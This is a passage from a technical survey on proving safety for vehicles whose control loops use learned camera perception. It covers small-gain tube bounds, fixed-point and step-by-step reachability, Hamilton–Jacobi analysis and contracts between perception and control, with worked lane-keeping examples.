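### The assumption inside the proof

The derivation used the slope bound at every step, which assumes that the vehicle never goes further than r from the data. Dean and colleagues make this assumption for all k, derive the bound on D, and then require that bound to be at most r. Taken literally, their proof assumes its conclusion. Solving for D also requires D to be finite, because an infinite D satisfies any inequality such as D ≤ 0.3 + 0.4·D.

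Induction over time closes both gaps. In Dean and colleagues' formula for the state, x(k) depends on the perception errors e(0) to e(k−1) but not on e(k). Let D* be the tube radius above, and suppose that it is at most r. Let E* = R0 + S·D*. Then D* = d + G·E* by construction.

1. At step 0 no perception error has affected the vehicle yet, so its distance from the data is at most d, which is at most D*.
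2. Suppose the distance has been at most D* at every step before k. The slope bound applied at each of those steps, so every error so far has been at most E*.
3. The distance at step k is then at most d + G·E*, which is D*.

Without the delay, the argument would fail even with G·S below one, because the slope bound is only local. The equations could have a second solution outside the tested region, as they did for the no-delay loop in the previous section.

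### A missing factor in the printed error bound

The error bound in the 2019 preprint has R0 + d in the numerator, although the steps of its proof give R0 + S·d. The conference poster by Dean and colleagues and Dean's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021), have the same formula. The printed bound is true but looser than necessary when S is below one, and it can be false when S is above one.

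The printed formula fails for the small system x(k+1) = 0.25·x(k) − 0.25·y(k) + w(k), where |w(k)| ≤ 0.2 and the perception error is e(x) = −0.1 − 2·|x|. Here G = 0.25, d = 0.2, R0 = 0.1 and S = 2, so the formula limits the size of the error to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the system starts at 0 and w is always 0.2, the state after two steps is 0.3375 and the error there has size 0.775, which is above that limit. The derived formula gives a limit of 0.5/0.5 = 1, which the error approaches but never passes. The gain condition and the tube radius do not use the faulty formula, so they are unaffected.

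### The running example

In the running example, take the lane centre as the only training point. Then R0 = 0.1, S = 0.4 and r = 1. A perception error of size 1 moves the car by 0.5 at the next step, and each later step halves the effect. If such errors occur at every step with the same sign, their effects add up to

G = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.

The disturbances of up to 0.1 add up in the same way to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. For a car that starts within 0.2 of the centre, the nominal deviation d is therefore 0.2. The condition allows a gain of up to (1 − 0.2)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 1.6, so a gain of 1 is acceptable. The tube radius and the error bound are

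D ≤ (0.2 + 0.1) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

E ≤ 0.1 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.3.

The induction in the previous section allowed an error of up to 0.5 and covered a car starting anywhere in the tested region. The small-gain calculation is too conservative for distant starts. For a car that starts at 0.8, d is 0.8 and the formula gives a tube radius of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which is outside the tested region, even though the one-step check proved that the car is safe. The radius is too large because the formula adds the largest effect of the starting offset to the largest effect of the perception errors, when the offset has mostly decayed by the time the errors have built up.

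The condition can fail in two ways. First, if the slope S is 1.2 instead of 0.4, then G·S is 1.2, each round of the loop adds more than the one before, and there is no finite tube. The car can actually diverge in this case, because the bound now permits the error e(x) = −1.2·x. The estimate is then −0.2·x, which has the wrong sign, so the controller steers outwards and the offset grows by 10 per cent at every step. Even without disturbances, a car that starts at 0.1 passes 1 at step 25.

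If S stays at 0.4 but engineers tested the perception map only up to an offset of 0.4, the loop still shrinks deviations, since G·S is 0.4, but the tube of radius 0.5 does not fit inside the tested region. The largest gain the condition allows is now (1 − 0.5)/(0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.77. With the worst errors and disturbances permitted, a car that starts at the centre passes 0.4 at the fifth step, after which the tests no longer bound the perception error. More testing would solve this problem, but with a slope of 1.2 the engineers would need a better perception map or a different controller.

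### Estimating the slope

Everything above takes S as known. To estimate it, Dean and colleagues collect extra samples around each training point, divide the change in error by the distance for each sample, and keep the largest ratio. The result, Ŝ, can be too low because the steepest direction may lie between samples. They prove that

S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + ε/τ) + L·ε/τ

under three assumptions. Every state within r of the training point has a sample within ε. The error function is Lipschitz in that range with constant L. The steepest ratio occurs at a distance of at least τ from the training point, which excludes the case where a tiny change in error over an even tinier distance produces a steep slope that no sample reveals. With Ŝ = 0.3, ε = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and L = 1, for example, S is at most 0.43.

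An engineer can choose ε but has to assume L and τ. If a narrow reflection caused the network to err between two samples, the true L would be very large, and the engineer could not detect this from the samples. In her thesis, Dean says such assumptions are "no more natural" than assuming S itself, and treats S as a given property of the problem.

The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Covering the neighbourhood of one training point takes about (r/ε)^n samples for n variables. If ε is a tenth of r, that means 10 samples for one variable, 1,000 for three and a million for six.

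### Designing a controller that meets the condition

The condition limits the gain, which the engineer can influence. Dean and colleagues apply it to a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints. Let Δ be the largest jump from one waypoint to the next, and let r_ref be the largest distance from a waypoint to the training data. Let W be the largest tracking error per unit of jump when perception is perfect. The nominal deviation is then at most Δ·W + r_ref, and the small-gain condition becomes

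(S + R0/r)·G + (Δ/r)·W + r_ref/r ≤ 1.

The three terms can add up to at most one. A controller that reacts weakly to its estimates may have a small G, but it follows the waypoints slowly, so W is large. A more accurate perception map or more training data allows larger jumps.

Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis to find a controller within this budget. The engineer chooses how the closed loop should respond to disturbances and errors, subject to linear equations that guarantee that some controller produces those responses. G and W are norms of the chosen responses, so the budget is a convex constraint and standard software can find the best solution.

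Meeting the budget makes the error bound finite but not necessarily small, so the controller design also includes the bound in its cost. The problem is convex for any fixed value of the bound, and a one-dimensional search finds a good value. In Dean's thesis, this step uses the error formula without S, so for slopes above one the design would understate the cost of perception errors. The vehicle would still stay within r of the data because the budget is correct.

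### Systems for which the condition is necessary

Small-gain conditions are based on the worst case at every point in the loop, so they can reject controllers that work. Dean and colleagues show that for one class of systems, the condition cannot be weakened using S alone. In this class, the task is to hold the vehicle at a point where perception is exact, and the most harmful sequence of bounded errors is constant. For these systems, they construct an error function with slope S = 1/G under which the vehicle does not settle at the point. Any weaker condition that used only S would accept this case. Their example is a vehicle whose command changes its velocity, with a controller from standard optimal control.

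The running example has the same property when R0 = 0, because every past error pushes the car in the direction opposite to the error's sign, so constant errors do the most harm. Its gain is 1, so the critical slope is also 1. If e(x) = −x, the estimate is always zero, so the controller never steers and the car stays at its current offset.

The condition is necessary in the sense that some error function with that slope causes failure, though others with the same slope may be harmless. With e(x) = +1.2·x, the estimate is 2.2·x and the offset changes from x to −0.1·x in one step, so the car returns to the centre almost immediately. The wrong-signed error e(x) = −1.2·x drove the car out of the lane, and an engineer who knows only S cannot tell which of the two errors is present.

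### Simulated driving with three perception maps

Dean and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In the synthetic one, a linear map uses 64 by 64 pixel images to estimate the position of a blurry white circle on a black background. The other uses 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They compared two perception maps on the CARLA images. One was a neural network with a single convolutional layer, fitted to about 30,000 images. The other was visual odometry, which matches features in a new image to features in a database of about 200 images with known positions.

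The vehicle had to follow a fixed periodic path. The training data came from a controller with perfect knowledge of the state, which drove the vehicle along the path with small random perturbations. The experiment then used two standard methods to design controllers, each with and without the small-gain condition. The LQG method minimises the average cost under random noise. The L1 method minimises the worst deviation under bounded noise, but without the small-gain condition it treats the size of the noise as independent of the vehicle's position.

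The preprint reports 200 runs, and the poster reports 100 for the CARLA cases. The controllers with the small-gain condition stayed close to the training data. Those without it drove the vehicle away from the data, where the perception error grew until perception and control failed. The L1 comparison is more informative because that controller already guards against bounded errors and lacks only the link between error and position.

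Dean and colleagues report on the poster that visual odometry failed less often than the neural network, even though it used far fewer images, and they relate this to the different slopes of the two error functions. Visual odometry's error may not have a bounded slope, because it can jump when feature matching fails. Dean and colleagues saw no unsafe behaviour when they used visual odometry with the robust controller, and they suggest that the controller kept the vehicle where matching works. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not cover this case. The simulated vehicle is also simpler than a car, since it can accelerate independently in two directions and has no steering geometry.

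### A uniform bound from dense sampling

Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, sample a whole region densely enough to bound the error by the same number everywhere in it, so the bound has no slope. Like the missed reflection in the previous section, their first example shows that one bad spot can be enough to cause failure, here even though the average error is zero. The system is unstable, and perception is exact throughout an interval except at a single point. The estimate is zero at that point and everywhere outside the interval. A suitable series of waypoints takes the system to the bad point, and from there it leaves the interval and diverges.

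Their perception map estimates the position as a weighted average of the positions recorded with similar-looking training images. To collect each image, the vehicle starts near the origin, drives towards a random target and takes a picture on arrival. A simpler, noisy sensor guides it during this phase and supplies the recorded positions. The targets come from a region about 40 per cent wider than the one where the bound must hold, so that states near the edge also have samples around them.

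Dean and Recht prove that, with high probability, the error then stays below a single number E at every state of the inner region. The vehicle's deviation is therefore at most d + G·E, as before. If that is no more than the radius of the region, the vehicle stays inside. Their proof uses the error bound "as long as" the vehicle is in the region, which the same induction over time justifies. In the running example, the error is at most 0.5 anywhere in the tested region, so the deviation is at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The slope gave a smaller bound on the deviation, 0.5, because it accounts for the smaller errors near the centre.

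Their controller treats the estimates as if they were true, and its extra cost compared with perfect perception is at most proportional to E. The bound on this extra cost shrinks slowly with more data, roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)) for T images and p measured position variables. Halving the bound takes about 64 times as many images for two variables and about 1,000 times as many for six.

In simulations, a drone with a downward-facing camera flew at a height of 40 metres after training on 2,000 images from circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. It could follow an ellipse with half-axes of 40 and 38 metres. On a narrower ellipse, with half-axes of 40 and 32 metres, it entered a sparsely sampled area, its estimation errors grew, and it left the training region. The estimates briefly became accurate again, but the drone did not recover.

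A simulated car failed to complete a path inside the area covered by its training positions. Its images also depended on its heading, which the training data did not cover densely, and errors from unfamiliar headings pushed it out of that area. The tested region therefore has to cover every variable that affects the image, even those the perception map does not estimate. The car completed the same path when it used a standard mapping method that adds new images to its database while driving.

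### Planning motions whose tubes stay in a trusted domain

The methods above apply to linear dynamics and a path near the training data. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules and Contraction Theory*, extend the approach to robots with nonlinear dynamics that find their own path around obstacles. Before the robot moves, their planner computes a tube around each candidate path and keeps only paths whose tubes stay inside a trusted domain, the set of states where the controller and state estimator both work and the training data cover the camera's images.

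The neural network estimates only the variables that a single image can reveal, such as position and heading. An observer, which is a model of the robot running alongside it, combines these estimates over time and fills in the others, such as speed. There are thus two distances to bound. Let a be the distance between the planned state and the true one, and b the distance between the true state and the observer's estimate. Chou and colleagues design the controller and observer by contraction theory, so that each distance shrinks at a known rate in the absence of disturbances. With disturbances, the rates of change satisfy

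a′ ≤ −λ₁·a + L·b + (disturbances)

b′ ≤ −λ₂·b + c·a + (disturbances and perception error near the plan).

L measures how strongly a wrong estimate disturbs the controller, and c measures how quickly the perception error grows as the robot leaves its planned path. For a motion of unlimited duration, these inequalities would keep both distances bounded only if (L/λ₁)·(c/λ₂) were below one, which is again a small-gain condition. Because a planned motion ends after a known time, Chou and colleagues can integrate the inequalities up to that time and use the resulting tube, even if it widens.

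They offer three ways to bound the perception error:

- A single number for the whole trusted domain. This is simple, but one spike in the error makes it large everywhere.
- A bound that grows with distance from the data, as in the work of Dean and colleagues. This is tight for narrow tubes and loose for wide ones.
- The largest training error inside the tube plus a fixed margin for the gaps between data points. This suits wide tubes if the data are dense.

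Only the bound that grows with distance from the training data makes c positive. The other two make c zero, although with the last bound a wider tube may still include training points with larger errors.

The planner builds a tree of possible motions by trying random commands. For each new branch, it computes the tubes and checks that the true state will avoid obstacles and stay in the trusted domain, that the estimate will stay where the controller and observer work, and that neither distance exceeds the range for which the constants hold. It discards any branch that fails. These checks rely on the tubes, which are valid only inside the trusted domain, so the argument is circular, as before. In continuous time, there is no delay between error and state to break the circle, but the state moves continuously. If the tube stays clear of the domain's edge, the robot would therefore have to leave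 the tube before it could leave the domain. It can't, because the tube is valid as long as the robot is in the domain.

Chou and colleagues compared their planner with one that skips the domain checks and one that assumes perfect state estimates. All three used the same controller and observer. For a simulated car with a depth camera, they trained the network on 250,000 images and planned 150 motions among obstacles. With the full planner, the car stayed inside its tubes every time. It left its tracking tube in 90 of 150 trials when the planner skipped the domain checks, and in 60 when the planner assumed perfect estimates. In one crash, the plan left the area covered by the training images, the estimates became inaccurate, and the controller steered by them. A simulated quadrotor, with a network trained on 140,000 images, never left its tracking tube with the full planner, but did so in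 61 of 150 trials without the domain checks and in 142 when the planner assumed perfect estimates.

The third test used a robot arm holding a rubber duck at an unknown angle. The planner had to move the arm so that the camera could determine each of the duck's three orientation angles to within 0.1 radians. It succeeded in all 100 trials, compared with 79 without the domain checks and 7 when the arm stood still. In one of the failed comparison trials, the arm moved too close to the camera and the duck fell out of view. In this task, the planner used its bound on perception error both to choose views of the duck and to avoid states with poor images.

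None of the three experiments tests the full loop in the two inequalities. The car and quadrotor used error bounds with c equal to zero. The arm used the bound that grows with distance, but its joint sensors gave the controller exact positions, so L was zero.

Chou and colleagues also estimate the constants from samples, using extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest observed values. Each estimate reaches its stated probability of being high enough only as the number of samples goes to infinity. If three constants each hold with probability 0.95 and their samples are independent, the whole guarantee holds with probability of at least about 0.86. The images in all three tests came from a simulator. The perception map also received the obstacles' positions as an input, which a robot in an unfamiliar place would have to estimate.

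## Computing the error bound and the reachable set as a fixed point

The small-gain condition describes perception by a single slope, while a more general method works with regions of states. The engineer guesses a region, finds the worst perception error in it, computes which states the vehicle can reach under errors of that size, and uses those states as the next guess. Whether the engineer can safely stop before the guesses settle depends on whether they are shrinking or growing.

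### The update

Let S be a region of states, and let E(S) be the largest perception error that the tests allow anywhere in S. If S extends beyond the tested region, E(S) is infinite. Let T(S) be the set of states that the closed loop can reach at any time from the allowed initial states if the perception error never exceeds E(S). (T is the update here, but in the section on induction it is the tested region.) A fixed point is a region with T(S) = S.

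For a fixed controller, the update is monotone, meaning that a larger region never gives a smaller result. Adding states to S cannot lower the worst error. A larger error bound still allows the smaller errors, so the vehicle can reach every state it could reach before.

Every monotone update on sets has a smallest and a largest fixed point, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The smallest is the intersection of all regions that the update maps into themselves, so it is the tightest bound this method can give. The largest may be useless, because if unlimited errors can send the vehicle anywhere, the set of all states is a fixed point. That fixed point places no limit on the perception error or on the states the vehicle can reach.

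A safety proof doesn't need an exact fixed point. If T(S) lies inside S, then the vehicle starts in S and errors of at most E(S) keep its next state in S, so by induction it never leaves. The theorem adds only that a best such region exists.

### The running example from above and from below

Suppose the car starts within 0.3 of the lane centre, and consider regions that extend a distance r to each side. For r up to 1, the worst error is E = 0.1 + 0.4·r. Under errors of at most E, an offset of x grows to at most 0.5·x + 0.5·E + 0.1 at the next step. Repeating this step brings the largest possible offset ever closer to E + 0.2, so the update is

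T(r) = 0.3 + 0.4·r.

The first three rows below start from the whole tested region, and the last three start from the initial states.

| Region used for the error bound | Region the car may reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.58 | 0.532 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.42 | 0.468 |
| 0.468 | 0.487 |

Both sequences approach the fixed point 0.5, but only the first gives a proven bound at every step, so the engineer can stop at any point in it. The update maps 1 to 0.7 and is monotone, so it must map 0.7 to something no larger than 0.7, and so on down the sequence.

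In the second sequence, the region the car may reach is always larger than the region used for the error bound. For example, an error bound for offsets up to 0.468 does not limit the error at 0.48, which the calculation allows the car to reach. With the worst errors and disturbances that the bounds permit, a car that starts at 0.3 actually passes 0.468 at the sixth step and 0.487 at the eighth.

More rounds don't help, because the sequence never reaches 0.5. A guess slightly above 0.5 does help. The update maps 0.51 to 0.504, which is inside the guess, so the car stays within 0.504 of the centre. The sequence from below suggested where to look, but the proof uses only this last check.

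Engineers who test perception only where they have seen the car go are iterating from below. If the car stayed within 0.42 on its test drives and they measured errors up to that offset, the calculation shows it may reach 0.468. If they then test up to 0.468, it may reach 0.487. They have to test beyond the states they observed, and then prove that the car stays within the larger range they tested.

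### The largest invariant set

Stopping a shrinking sequence early is not always safe. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) studies the largest invariant set within given limits, which contains all the states from which a vehicle can safely start. In the systems it covers, each step multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a disturbance w, both of which can vary within known sets. The running example has this form inside the tested region. The part of the perception error that grows with the offset makes the multiplier vary between 0.3 and 0.7, and the rest combines with the original disturbance to give a w of up to 0.15.

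Their method starts with all states inside the limits and, in each round, deletes those from which the vehicle could leave the remaining set in one step. After k rounds, a vehicle starting from any remaining state is sure to stay within the limits for k steps, but it might leave at the next one. The remaining set is invariant only once a round deletes nothing.

In the running example, the first round deletes nothing, because a car that starts anywhere in the tested region has an offset of at most 0.85 one step later. If the error slope is 1.2 instead of 0.4, the multiplier can be as large as 1.1. The largest remaining offset then falls from 1 to 0.773, 0.566, 0.378, 0.207 and 0.052 over five rounds, and the sixth round deletes everything. Stopping after two rounds would mean calling offsets up to 0.566 safe, even though no starting point is safe.

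Wang and Axehill show that the largest invariant set is the greatest fixed point of this deletion procedure. They also give conditions under which the procedure finishes in a finite number of rounds, and an explicit upper bound on that number. These conditions include that the system is stable and that some smaller invariant set lies strictly inside the limits.

### Why the iteration can fail

Software usually encloses reachable sets in simple shapes such as boxes, which include some states the vehicle cannot reach. This excess can build up from step to step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares its method with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that draws a new box at each time step. For a simulated rover, NNV 2.0's set of potentially unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the paper's over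 half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds.

In the running example, software that overstated each reachable interval by 40 per cent would map 1 to 0.98, which still proves safety. If it overstated them by 50 per cent, it would map 1 to 1.05, and the proof would fail even though the car is as safe as before.

The software may also not be monotone, for instance because it chooses a different kind of enclosure for a smaller region. This is harmless once a region has passed the check, because the engineer can intersect each new result with the previous region, and the exact update still maps every such intersection into itself.

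If the gain is too high, neither direction can succeed. The small-gain condition requires a product to be below one, and in the running example that product is the slope of the update, 0.4. With an error slope of 1.2, the update becomes 0.3 + 1.2·r, which is larger than r for every interval.

Redesigning the controller in each round can break monotonicity. Suppose the engineer prefers gentle steering and lowers the factor from 0.5 to 0.25 whenever the worst error is below 0.32. The gentler controller corrects disturbances more slowly, and its update is 0.5 + 0.4·r. Starting from 1, the guesses fall to 0.7, 0.58 and 0.532. The worst error is now below 0.32, so the engineer switches to the gentler controller, and the next guess rises to 0.713. This puts the worst error above 0.32 again, so the engineer switches back, and the guesses keep cycling through roughly 0.71, 0.59 and 0.53.

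Smith, Yin and Arcak (2019), in *Continuous Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, use a loop of this kind to keep a complex system close to a simplified model of it. If the bound on the difference is too large, they tighten the limits on the simplified model and redesign the controllers. They call the procedure heuristic, but it took only a few rounds in their two examples.

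One remedy is to replace the non-monotone update with monotone upper and lower bounds, as *Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes* (2026) does for general functions. In the steering example, 0.5 + 0.4·r is an upper bound for both controllers, and its fixed point is about 0.833. This value is inside the tested region, so the car stays within 0.833 of the centre with either controller, even if the engineer switches between them during a drive.

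### Reachability one step at a time

In step-by-step reachability, the software bounds the perception error over the initial states, computes where the vehicle can be one step later, bounds the error over that new set, and repeats, without needing a region chosen in advance. In the running example, the largest offset grows from 0.3 to 0.36, 0.402 and then 0.431 over three steps.

These numbers also start low and rise, but each is sound. The bound of 0.402 applies only to the second step and depends only on errors at offsets the car can have at the first step. The iteration from below failed because its bounds were taken to hold at all future times.

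A step-by-step proof covers only the steps that the software has computed, unless the set stops growing. If the set at one step lies inside the set at the previous step, then all later sets do too. This happens immediately when starting from 0.51, because the next offset is at most 0.507, but it never happens when starting from 0.3. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) uses this kind of fixed point for autonomous driving. Since enclosures are less accurate for large initial sets, the method divides the initial states into parts and looks for a fixed point that the reachable sets of the other parts eventually enter.

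At each step, the software needs a bound on perception error over the set it has just computed. Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions, each with its own statistical error bound, and apply the bound of the region that the reachable set has entered. When the set overlaps several regions, the computation splits into branches. They save time by discarding branches that lie inside others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also merges branches that lie close together, which makes the enclosure somewhat larger.

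### Calculating the images

An alternative to measuring errors is to calculate which images the camera could record from a set of states. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this for neural networks that turn images directly into commands. It splits the image into objects, such as the two links of a robot arm, and describes how each one moves or rotates in the image as the state changes.

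For a range of states, the software computes upper and lower bounds on the brightness of every pixel of each object and combines them into bounds on the whole image. Standard tools for neural networks turn the image bounds into bounds on the controller's command, and the equations of motion give the next set of states. The software then repeats the calculation for that set.

Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulated tasks with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image took 4.3 seconds per step for a pendulum, 17.3 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart, and 26.2 seconds for a two-link arm. Earlier methods could not enclose the reachable states of the last two tasks for even one step under such image changes. The new bounds stayed useful for several steps but loosened over time, especially for the arm's second link.

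The guarantee requires an exact rule that gives the image for each state. Such a rule exists for a simulator that draws a few rigid shapes, but not for a road in the rain. Estornell and colleagues say that applying the result to a real scene would require further guarantees about how the simulation differs from reality.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, learn the rule from data. Their world model is a small neural network that generates a camera image from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as the height of the sun. At each step, their software bounds the images this network can produce over the current set of states and all allowed conditions. The conditions may change arbitrarily between steps, so the proof covers even sudden jumps in the sun's position.

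Their main test case was a car that must stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. They divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells and examined up to 11.9 seconds of driving from each cell. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, and as falsified if the search finds at least one crash.

They first used an existing greyscale image generator. Their verifier verified 6,536 cells and falsified the other 3,464 in 1,043 hours on graphics processors, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. With their own world model for colour images, they verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825.

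In the greyscale test, forward analysis and its refinements verified 2,759 cells. Another 3,774, more than half of those verified, needed a backward calculation, which showed that the car could not reach the obstacle from an intermediate set of states in the time left.

These results hold for a car whose camera produces the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely those images resemble held-out simulator frames, but did not formally bound the difference. The colour model was trained on simulated drives in which the controller knew the true distance. Those drives started at least 5 metres from the obstacle and at 2 metres per second or faster, whereas the verified grid starts at zero for both. A car that misjudges the distance brakes at different moments and may pass through combinations of distance and speed that were rare in the training drives. The circular dependence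 therefore returns in the image model, which has to be accurate in every state the verified car can reach.

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backward from the failure states to find every state from which the vehicle could reach one. Lin and colleagues apply it to a fixed controller whose state estimate is the true state plus a bounded error. They assume the error takes the most harmful value within its bound at every moment.

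A trajectory's safety margin is its smallest distance to the failure set, with distances inside the set counted as negative. The method assigns each state the smallest margin that any permitted errors and disturbances can produce within the time limit. If this value is positive, a vehicle starting in that state is safe. The software computes the values by solving a differential equation on a grid of states.

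In the aircraft study, a neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The grid has about a million points, and each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

Lin and colleagues obtained the error bound from runway images made with the flight simulator X-Plane. A bound with 99 per cent coverage is just large enough to contain 99 per cent of the errors on those images. They proved the aircraft safe from its starting point for coverage up to 99.68 per cent. At 99.7 per cent the original controller failed, but some controllers with different settings were still safe.

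Coverage, like the conformance percentages of Hsieh and colleagues, is not the probability of a safe run. A 20-second run at 20 images per second produces 400 images. If errors on the runway were distributed as in the test set, on average more than one image per run would have an error outside the 99.68 per cent bound.

Lin and colleagues do not state which positions and headings the test images cover. They apply the same bound at every point of a grid that extends 11 metres from the centreline and 28 degrees to either side of straight ahead. They remark that one can always choose a bound large enough for every error that occurs in use, but which errors occur depends on where the aircraft goes. An engineer could compute the states the aircraft can reach under the bound and check that the test images cover them all.

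Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead use a simulator to sample the perception network's output at every point of a uniform grid of states. They combine these outputs with the controller and compute backwards from the failure states to find the states that lead to them. This avoids the circular dependence within the grid, because they sample states whether or not the vehicle is likely to visit them. The result is approximate and covers one environment at a time, and the method can miss errors between grid points.

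Simulated drives are a poor substitute for the backward calculation. In a second study, Lin and colleagues used random errors to simulate a rover 10,000 times from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

### Negotiating contracts between components

The same circular dependence arises when the components of a system affect one another. For example, each room in a building stays within its temperature limits if its neighbours do, and the neighbours depend on that room in turn. In *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023) adjust the contracts between such components until they are compatible.

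For each component, the algorithm calculates the largest range of influences from its neighbours that the component can tolerate while staying in its permitted region. It then calculates the component's guaranteed region, which is the smallest region in which the component is certain to stay under those influences. Both relations are monotone, because a larger permitted region allows a larger range of influences, and a larger range of influences requires a larger guaranteed region. If a component's guaranteed region is too large for its neighbours to tolerate, the algorithm shrinks the component's permitted region and repeats the calculations.

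In the heating example, the rooms form a ring. Each starts between 24 and 26 degrees and must stay between 20 and 30. In the first round, a room can stay within its limits if its neighbours stay within about 2.1 degrees of 25, but each room is only guaranteed to stay within 5 degrees of 25. The algorithm therefore reduces the permitted deviation to 2.1 degrees. Each room can meet this new limit if its neighbours stay within about 1.7 degrees of 25, and each is now guaranteed to stay within about 1.2, so the contracts are compatible. The amount of computation is the same for a thousand rooms as for ten because the rooms are identical.

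Stopping the algorithm early proves nothing here, because the contracts from the first round are inconsistent with each other. If the algorithm succeeds, the system is safe, but the system may still be safe if it fails, because the search covers only regions of a chosen shape and polynomial certificates up to a chosen degree. Tan and colleagues prove that when the components form no loops, the algorithm finds suitable contracts of this form if any exist. For identical components, it finds a common contract if there is one, though the number of rounds may have no limit. They have no such result for general networks with loops.

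In a perception contract, the two components are the vehicle and the perception map. In the running example, a car that starts within 0.3 of the centre stays within 1 if the error never exceeds 0.8. The tests guarantee an error of at most 0.5 in that region, so each component's guarantee meets the other's assumption in the first round.

*Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2022) chooses the contracts by solving an optimisation problem. The contracts are zonotopes, symmetric shapes built by adding line segments, and the algorithm can adjust each segment's length separately. A single function measures how far the guarantees are from meeting the assumptions, and it is zero when all the contracts hold at the same time.

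This function is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Each component calculates how a small change in the contracts would affect it and shares the result, and the components use these results to move towards agreement on the contracts. The algorithm designs the controllers at the same time. Redesigning them does not cause the cycling seen earlier, because every change is chosen to reduce the same convex function. Ghasemi and colleagues applied the method to a system with tens of thousands of dimensions.

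The method requires linear dynamics and zonotope contracts. A learned perception map adds another difficulty, because its worst error may not be a convex function of the region's size. The worst error is convex in the running example, where a region is self-consistent if 0.3 + 0.4·r ≤ r, which gives r ≥ 0.5 without iteration. If the error jumped at certain offsets, the self-consistent values of r could form several separate intervals, and a search that started in the wrong place could miss them.

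## Building and refining contracts from test data

The induction, the small-gain condition and the fixed-point calculation all take a bound on the perception error as given. For a real camera and neural network, engineers have only samples, each pairing a true state with the network's estimate of it. They must use these to build a contract M that contains the network's estimates but is narrow enough to prove safety. They can either calculate which errors the requirement tolerates and then test whether the network's errors are among them, or fit M to the measured errors and then try to prove the requirement.

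### Working back from the requirement

In the running example, suppose a car within 1 of the lane centre must still be within 1 at the next step. The next offset is 0.5·(x − e) + w, and w can shift it by up to 0.1, so the requirement holds if 0.5·|x − e| is at most 0.9. The error e can therefore range from x − 1.8 to x + 1.8. At the centre, the car tolerates an error of 1.8 in either direction. At x = 1 it tolerates errors from −0.8 to 2.8, because an estimate that exaggerates the offset makes the car steer back more sharply. The largest error limit that works in both directions across the whole region is 0.8. The measured error is at most 0.5, so the perception map passes.

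Hsieh and colleagues did the same for their lane-keeping car in 2021, using an optimisation solver for the algebra. They started from an invariant that the car satisfies when perception is perfect, and divided the car's positions and headings into cells. They then built M for each cell as follows:

1. Fit a linear function that predicts the network's estimate from the true offset and heading. This captures any consistent bias.
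2. Find the smallest distance between this prediction and an estimate that would make the car violate the invariant at the next step, starting from any state in the cell.
3. Let M(x) be a ball around the prediction, with a radius just below that distance.

The requirement determines the radius, regardless of how widely the samples scatter. Correctness therefore holds by construction, but it remains an open question how many of the network's real estimates fall inside the balls. Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the contract into the controller's C code and verified the result with CBMC, a program analysis tool. Code can differ from the formulas it implements, for example in how it avoids dividing by zero.

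The samples came from a simulator and covered offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees in a lane 4 metres wide. They included roads with two, four and six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. For the farm robot, the samples covered three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. In both studies, a larger share of estimates fell inside M(x) when the cells were smaller, because a linear function fits a small cell better and the radius has to allow for fewer bad states. Testing the car only on two-lane roads also raised the share.

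In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues published a revised version of this work, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They tested each cell with at least 300 images, enough to say with 90 per cent confidence that the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Computing the contract took 7 to 10 seconds per cell. The revision also corrects the offset at which the farm robot hits the corn to 0.38 metres, half the width of the row, and treats 0.228 metres as the limit of the sampled region.

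### How the choice of invariant affects the contract

The contract performed worst around the lane centre, where the car is safest. Hardly any of the network's estimates in those cells fell inside M(x). The invariant required that the tracking error, which combines the offset and the heading, never increase. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so any misperception that makes it steer violates the invariant. The same happens in the running example without disturbances. At a positive offset x, the offset does not grow if e is between −x and 3·x, a range that shrinks to nothing at the centre.

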